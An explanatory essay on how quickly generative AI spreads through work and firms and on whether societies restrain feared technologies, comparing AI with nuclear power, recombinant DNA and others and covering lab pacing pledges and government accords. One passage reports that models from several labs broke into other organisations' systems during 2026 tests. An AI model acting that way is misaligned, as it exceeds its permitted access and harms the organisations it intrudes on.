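Electricity, tractors and computers are famous cases and may not be typical. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. The average lag was roughly 120 years for steamships and about 15 for personal computers. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization,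 extended the work to 31 technologies and 139 countries. It put the average lag at 41 years and found that lags had shortened.

Some of the shortening in adoption lags may be an artifact of the data. An invention that is only 30 years old can't yet show a lag of 45 years, and the average leaves out countries that haven't adopted it. But mobile phones reached most of the world within a few decades, so the trend is probably real.

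The 45-year figure measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, though people sometimes quote it as the time a technology needs to transform an economy. Generative AI arrived in most of the world with almost no lag, because anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT within months of its release.

Comin and Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (2013) that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how early they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they use them. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that AI use differs even among rich countries, with large gaps between the United States and Europe. They attribute these gaps partly to how firms manage staff and whether firms encourage workers to use AI.

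### Kurzweil's chart of mass use

Kurzweil's best-known evidence on adoption is a chart in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It shows how long each invention took to reach a quarter of Americans:

| Invention | Starting year | Years to reach a quarter of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 |
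| World Wide Web | 1991 | 7 |

Generative AI continues the pattern. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using such tools by late 2024.

The pattern depends heavily on the starting years, however. Kurzweil counts television from an early demonstration but mobile phones from their commercial launch. If we count mobile phones from the first handheld call in 1973 and the internet from the start of its forerunner in 1969, they took 23 and 29 years, about as long as television. The web also spread quickly because it ran over existing telephone lines to computers that many people already owned, whereas telephone companies had to run a wire to every house.

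A more basic objection is that the chart shows how many households have a technology, but not how much they use it. A house with one electric light counts the same as a house full of electric appliances. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that when they measured how much people used a technology, its spread no longer followed the usual S-curve. Ownership can't exceed 100% of households, but use per household can keep rising, as electricity use did for decades after nearly all American homes had it.

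### Many users, few hours

The same distinction explains why people can draw opposite conclusions from one survey of AI use. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly survey Americans aged 18 to 64. The first row of this table comes from their *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), and the other rows come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which reports their figures for the second quarter of 2026.

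| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all (2025) | 54.6% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 2.2% |

More than half of adults have adopted AI, yet it saves about one working hour in 45. The last two rows cover all workers' hours, including those of people who never use AI. Dividing these figures by the share of workers who use AI shows that the average user spends about 16% of the work week using it, or six and a half hours out of 40, and saves a little over two hours, which is about 21 minutes per hour of use.

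Other surveys found similar time savings. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (Stepler, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey in which about a third of users said AI let them finish tasks one to two hours faster. CBS News adds that a quarter saved less than an hour. All these figures are workers' own estimates, and METR's first experiment with software developers showed that such estimates can be wrong even about whether AI saves time.

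AI use at work is growing, but slowly compared with AI capability. The share of work hours in which people use AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a little under two years, doubling roughly every three years. METR's time horizon, a measure of capability, doubles about every 3.6 months. If the share kept doubling at its present rate, it would reach half of all work hours in the mid-2030s.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did, and which of those they did with AI. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. The share using AI did not pass 70% for any single task. People doing nearly identical work often differ in whether they use AI.

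Clerical workers use AI less than researchers had predicted based on their tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy and compliance rules may hold them back, and that liability may limit use in work involving care or safety. They also found that people with more experience of AI use it for more tasks. This suggests that much of the effort goes into learning to use AI in the first place. If so, people should keep using it for more tasks even if the models don't improve.

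But counting hours can miss work that AI does on its own. Someone who gives an agent a job and goes to lunch may report hardly any hours of AI use, even if the agent does a day's work. This may be why the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI has grown much faster than the hours people report. In September 2025 Anthropic found that 77% of the tasks businesses sent to its models through their own software were automation, with little human involvement, compared with about half of the tasks in its chat app.

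That figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which the company classifies what customers use its Claude models for. The Decoder reports that use has broadened, with the ten most common tasks making up 19% of traffic in the chat app in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, although coding still led with 35%. But Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that collaboration between people and AI had increased slightly, so customers were not steadily handing all their work over to AI.

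Records of conversations with AI leave out people who don't use it, and they can misrepresent those who do. Bick and colleagues point out that more than 15% of conversations in OpenAI's data count as editing written material, a task that is part of the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who polishes a contract with ChatGPT looks like an editor in the data, because the software that sorts conversations usually has no information about the user's job.

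### What firms report

Results from surveys of firms differ even more. Around the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI according to one large survey and 78% according to another.

The lower figure comes from the Census Bureau, which counts every firm equally regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows that weighting firms by number of employees raises the share from 18% to 32%. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share is 50 to 60%. The higher figure comes from *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) study that surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 78% of the American firms surveyed and 69% of all the firms surveyed used some kind of AI.

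The Census Bureau also changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no before the change and yes after it, so comparing figures across the change exaggerates growth. Under the old question, there had been signs of a stall, and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the share of Americans working at firms that used AI had slipped to 11%.

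Growth has since resumed. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* quotes an analysis of the bureau's data in which the share of firms using AI rose from 17.7% in January 2026 to 21.7% in July. Around the turn of the year, firms' plans had implied 22% within six months, and their plans had also proved accurate in the first half of 2025. If the share keeps rising by eight points a year, half of American firms will use AI by early 2030. That would be faster than electric power spread through factories, though a firm can count as an AI user after very little effort.

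Most firms that use AI still make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of them use it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it only to help people with tasks, and only 2% have cut jobs because of it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, among small firms that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their main operations. The 15% figure is more striking because these firms are hardly typical small businesses.

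In the NBER study, 89% of executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, much less than the time workers say they save. Executives may not notice small gains, particularly since they used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. Some of the saved time also never becomes output. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports on a survey in which 59% of users put the time into more or better work, but 28% used it to avoid overtime and 23% took breaks or dealt with personal matters. The last two uses benefit workers but don't raise their firm's sales per employee.

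On average, executives expect a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times as much. However, 60% of them expect no effect in that period. Klement's *High hopes* compares the survey to a Rorschach test, in which optimists see accelerating adoption and sceptics see benefits that are always still to come.

### AI in the productivity statistics

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). AI can't have caused all of this improvement, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Growth over the latest year was also no faster than the average since 2019, so there is no sign in these figures that productivity growth sped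 up as AI spread.

Productivity statistics might not show a gain from AI even if workers' estimates of the time it saves are right. Hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work in a little under two years. If people had turned every saved hour into output, AI would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. But statisticians have just revised second-quarter growth from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%, a correction twice as large as that effect.

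Computers also had a weak measured effect at this stage. David cites an estimate that computers and software added about 0.26 percentage points a year to economic growth between 1987 and 1993, when economists were puzzling over Solow's remark. We therefore can't tell from a weak effect in the statistics whether AI will lead to a surge, as electricity did, or only modestly improve office work.

According to the same release, workers received 53% of the value of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Electrification reduced labour's share in North Carolina's factories while raising average wages. But labour's share of American output was falling long before generative AI, so the record low is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

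### Where the comparison may fail

AI spreads over networks that already exist, which removes much of the delay that came from infrastructure and finance. A factory owner in 1905 needed a power line, motors and eventually a new building to use electricity, while an office needs only a subscription to use AI. Workers can also start using AI without their employer, whereas factory workers could not bring their own electric motors to work. In the survey, 19% of small-business workers said that employees experimenting by themselves had mostly driven adoption, compared with 11% who credited guidance from the organisation.

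AI can also help to install itself, whereas a dynamo could not help to design the factory it powered. David thought that fitting computers to people was harder than wiring a factory, and for decades people had to learn each program's menus and commands. Now they can describe what they want in ordinary language. An AI agent can also move records between incompatible systems, write the software that connects them and prepare training material for staff.

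Approval procedures can also delay adoption because they can last indefinitely, whereas a steam engine eventually wears out and its owner has to choose a replacement. David gave this as a reason to expect computers to meet even more inertia than electricity did. Reorganising also means deciding whose department shrinks, and the people who know the work best may have the most to lose.

AI's work needs checking that electric motors hardly did, because a wrong figure in an AI-written report looks like a right one, while a motor that fails stops turning. The time people spend checking limits how much faster the work can go (Amdahl's law). More reliable models would shorten the checking, and some firms will skip it, but someone is still responsible for mistakes. A doctor or engineer who signs off AI's work remains liable for it, and better software alone can't change that. Driverless taxis became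 common only after companies had shown that their cars were safe and accepted responsibility for them.

New firms can avoid much of this because they have nothing to reorganise. The best electric factories appeared first in growing industries such as tobacco and vehicles, where companies were building new plants anyway. A start-up that designs its work around AI from the start can go straight to the equivalent of unit drive. It still has to win customers from established firms, which may take years in banking or medicine but much less time in software.

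Narayanan and Kapoor assume in their stages that people do the adapting, as they did with every earlier general-purpose technology. If AI becomes able to redesign a firm's work and check the results better than its managers can, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to how long the redesign takes, though it may still help in estimating how long owners, insurers and courts take to let AI do it.

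## Whether societies hold back technologies they fear

Owners, insurers and courts often wait until they trust a new technology. Occasionally people go further and hold back one that works and somebody wants. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for people who could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would mostly fall on others.

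Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, thinks restraint is more common than it looks. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he points out that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as Hiroshima's, but it was never built. Maas argues that we overlook such cases because unbuilt technologies leave few traces, and because people later assume they would never have worked.

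In an online comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidate cases. Many are weak evidence. Poor batteries seem a likelier reason for the decline of early electric cars than the one he gives, that buyers found petrol cars more masculine. America's nuclear-powered aircraft were too expensive as well as too dangerous. The useful cases for forecasting AI are those where the technology worked and somebody badly wanted it.

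### Technologies that people held back

| Technology | Who wanted it | Who slowed it, and how | How long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists | The biologists themselves, then their main American funder | About seven months, then several years of strict rules | Small |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and governments | Protesters, voters and regulators, through bans and safety rules | Decades in some countries | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year |
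| Supersonic airliners | Aircraft makers and governments | The US Congress and aviation regulator, by ending subsidies and banning flights over land | Over 50 years | Longer journeys |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe | Seed companies and some farmers | Shoppers, campaigners and governments, by withholding approval | Since 1998 | Smaller harvests of some crops |
| Human cloning | Very few people | Governments, through bans | Since 1997 | Small |
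| Babies from gene-edited embryos | Some researchers and parents | Scientific bodies and governments | One known breach, in 2018 | Unknown |

The pause in genetics is the closest precedent for pacing AI, because the people who called for it meant it to be temporary. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium might carry a tumour virus's genes out of the laboratory. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them within three years, because the accidents scientists had feared did not happen.

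This worked partly because the field was small. Its members depended on the same journals and funders, and none of them yet had a product to sell.

Opposition to nuclear power lasted much longer and cost far more. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction. Then opponents and regulators slowed construction, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn. Plants stayed expensive, so utilities ordered fewer of them. Restricting the use of a technology can therefore slow its development too.

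Perhaps nobody was tempted by the full value of nuclear power, though, because much of the benefit is cleaner air, which a utility cannot sell. According to AI Impacts, the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who would have profited.

Supersonic airliners were easier to give up. In 1964 the American government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flights over land. Britain and France built Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service because it burned so much fuel. In 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the ban.

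European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, two years after Britain admitted that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from beef. The beef scandal had made shoppers distrust official assurances about food, though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize grown mostly in Spain. Europe does, however, import large amounts of GM soya to feed its animals.

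This fits a pattern that the Harvard scholar Calestous Juma found in 600 years of disputes over new technologies. In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016), he argues that resistance grows when people expect the benefits to go to a few while the risks spread widely, or expect the risks to come soon and the benefits much later. GM crops mainly helped seed companies and farmers, so shoppers saw little reason to accept even a small risk.

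Juma (2016), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, adds that arguments about safety and morality often conceal economic interests. Technology Liberation Front (2016), a blog that opposes most regulation of technology, highlights his chapter on margarine. American dairy farmers persuaded five states to require makers to dye margarine pink. Restraint does not always come from prudence, and fears that protect an established business deserve extra suspicion.

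Hardly anybody wanted human clones, and dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Editing embryos interests more people because it could prevent inherited diseases. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No other group has announced such a birth, but in 2025 two American start-ups said they were working towards embryo editing.

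### Where restraint failed

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear chain reactions, so that Germany could not use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, but American physicists agreed to stop in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that their papers had stopped appearing, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. When it became clear that Germany had no bomb, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the American project for reasons of conscience.

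Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, fewer than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Treaties, inspections and promises of American protection persuaded many countries to go without the bomb, but not those that felt they needed it most.

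The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist revealed the scale of the programme when he defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

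### What made restraint last

This table gives rough ratings of the cases, and of AI, on four conditions that might make restraint easier. Eight cases are too few to prove a rule.

| Technology | Few producers | Hard to hide | Little to gain | A shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | No | No | Ended as planned |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lasted in some countries |
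| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Lasted |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly lasted |
| Human cloning | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Has lasted so far |
| Gene-edited babies | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | One known breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Nine countries have them |
| Soviet bioweapons | Yes | No | No | No | Failed |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Undecided |

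Restraint was easiest where there was little to gain, and it failed worst where the gain seemed large and the work was easy to hide. Having few producers isn't enough to ensure restraint, since the Soviet programme had only one. AI has the same ratings as nuclear weapons, where most countries held back but the most powerful did not.

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and nearly all of them depend on one chip manufacturer, which makes an agreement to hold back AI possible. But Chinese developers are only months behind, so more companies may soon have to agree to it.

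People can see a large data centre but not what it is calculating. AI Impacts contrasts this with nuclear power, where an unauthorised plant would become obvious early in its construction.

**Little to gain.** AI clearly fails this test. Anthropic has just held the largest stock-market listing in history, and armies want AI as well. Commercial pressure is much stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, which could never be sold to a billion customers.

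A shock may lead a society to hold back a technology. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three such cases when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite accidents decades later, but it can't tell how far the accidents caused the opposition and how far they gave existing opponents a good argument. The AI incidents killed nobody, so they will probably have less effect than Chernobyl did.

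Two more differences make AI harder to restrain than these conditions suggest. First, to someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, but a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Even if people followed AI rules as well as they follow nuclear safety rules, that might not be enough. Second, blocking the construction of nuclear plants slowed the whole technology, whereas a company can improve an AI model for months without releasing it.

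Regulators could make AI advance more cautiously. They take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they tend to refuse. AI Impacts thinks this helped to delay covid vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the delay led to 100,000 to a million deaths, though this figure is very uncertain. No regulator has to approve every frontier model, but one that did might be just as cautious, for better or worse.

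### The letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail and that his company wasn't training GPT-5 yet. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and it released its first model in November.

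The letter may have had more influence on governments. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November and set up an institute to test models. At a second summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. Other warnings and the success of ChatGPT also contributed, so it is hard to say how much the letter changed.

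Musk's behaviour shows why signatures are weak evidence. A person can sincerely want everyone to stop but not want to stop alone, and the letter included no way to check whether the others had stopped.

### What Anthropic delayed

Three years later, on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories themselves endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic has since gone furthest, delaying the first stage of training its next frontier model by six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

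The newsletter Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause happened. Outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the start of training, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models in November.

Even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the October prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That seems to be good evidence that the delay is real, but it doesn't establish the exact dates or the reason.

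The delay is also too small to show up in public measurements. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by 14 points a year, so a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points, which the usual gaps between releases could hide. The delay affects only the first stage of training for a new model, so Anthropic can keep improving the models it already has.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check. During those 14 days, a new frontier model may be used for safety research but not to make its successors more capable. If Anthropic finishes such a model every three months, the rule keeps the newest one out of capability research about 15% of the time. Researchers can still use the previous model during those weeks, so the rule slows the company by much less than 15%. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and has not said that anyone will check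 or publish a record of how it uses the model.

Anthropic's record on voluntary restraint is mixed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed releasing its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In 2026 it held Claude Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei estimates that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Both decisions delayed a release but did not delay training.

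Anthropic has also changed promises when they became inconvenient. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before any of its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a third-level model without fully defining the fourth-level safeguards. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule it wrote before it understood the problem, but a rule it can revise alone will not reassure a rival.

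### What the other companies did

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models before it endorsed pacing. In August, Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* that the company had stopped this training for two weeks after finding safety risks in GPT-6 Astra. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September.

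OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, because the model had failed its safety requirements, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports. The timing made this a bigger sacrifice than a pause nobody can see. But OpenAI had added two other GPT-6 models the week before, and people were using GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the cancellation seems to have removed one model from the series without slowing OpenAI for long.

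Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called Amodei's essay the "right path forward". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* also reports that in July he had proposed an industry body that would test models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. That body does not exist, and there is no sign that Google has postponed any of its own training runs.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" in support of Anthropic's call to slow down, but his own company's slow progress is not restraint. xAI planned to release its next major model, Grok 5, in the first quarter of 2026 and was still training it in December. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that xAI's engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software that trains and runs its models. In November Musk predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. He also profits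 from Anthropic's growth, because his data centre supplies the company under an agreement that covers about 325,000 chips.

The table separates what outsiders can observe from what they must take on trust.

| Step | What outsiders can check | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | It disclosed a delay to investors | The dates and reasons |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Almost nothing | That researchers follow it |
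| OpenAI's training pause | Almost nothing | What stopped, and for how long |
| OpenAI's cancelled release | The public never got GPT-6.1 Astra | That OpenAI didn't use it internally |
| OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 | It has not listed them | That safety was the reason |
| Evaluators inside companies | The reports they publish | Whatever the companies withhold |

Evaluators could move several of these items into the middle column. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with them. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that the companies are letting evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, not showing them everything an employee would see. An evaluator would not need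 trade secrets to check a training date or a log of which projects used a new model, so companies could make these two promises verifiable fairly easily.

### What governments have done

The American government has mostly relied on the companies. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

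- the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team checks that monitoring
- an outside auditor checks it again
- a committee of independent board members oversees the rest

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or method of testing, so each company can choose its own. The controls concern safety, and none limits how fast a company may advance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

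Congress has debated binding rules all year. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one week in June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published its own plan for federal law, and two members of Congress proposed a bipartisan draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports three major proposals by 4 December, none of which had become law. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, from one working week to more than seven working months.

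Companies can ask for different rules in private than in public. Amodei's November essay calls for regulators who can block dangerous models. According to Tech Trenches, a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, and that Politico reported on in October, would have let the government stop a model only by going to court over an imminent risk. The risk had to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The essay came six weeks later, so it may reflect a change of mind. The version Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will show whether it does.

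In July 2026, an amendment postponed the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported. Companies whose AI screens job applicants, for example, now have until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026, and makers of products such as medical devices have until August 2028. People will also wait longer for the protection these duties provide.

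The United States and China have started to talk about AI. In September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and in November Trump said he and President Xi both wanted "joint guardrails", without giving details. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. A hotline may prevent a misunderstanding without slowing either country. But the United States and the Soviet Union also began with a hotline, in 1963, and signed their first treaty limiting missiles nine years later.

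### What the public wants

Americans have told pollsters for years that they would rather go slowly on AI. In a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In a Future of Life Institute survey that autumn, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever.

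The first and last of these sponsors campaign for tighter control of AI, which may have influenced their questions. Gallup's partner wants America to stay ahead of China in technology, so Gallup's result is harder to dismiss. All three surveys came before the break-ins of 2026.

Such majorities haven't led to a law, perhaps because people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. More than half of American adults use generative AI, and few of them would want to give it up. Juma found that people embrace even clumsy and expensive technologies that help them do what they want. By his reasoning, opposition would grow if people came to think that AI enriches a few companies while everyone else risks losing their jobs or worse.

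People who live near a proposed data centre already have a specific project to oppose. So far their opposition has mostly moved projects elsewhere, but AI Impacts notes that the movement against nuclear power also grew from local disputes. In 1964 a utility abandoned a reactor at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, after residents fought it for years. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the country had a way to dispose of their waste, and the ban is still in force.
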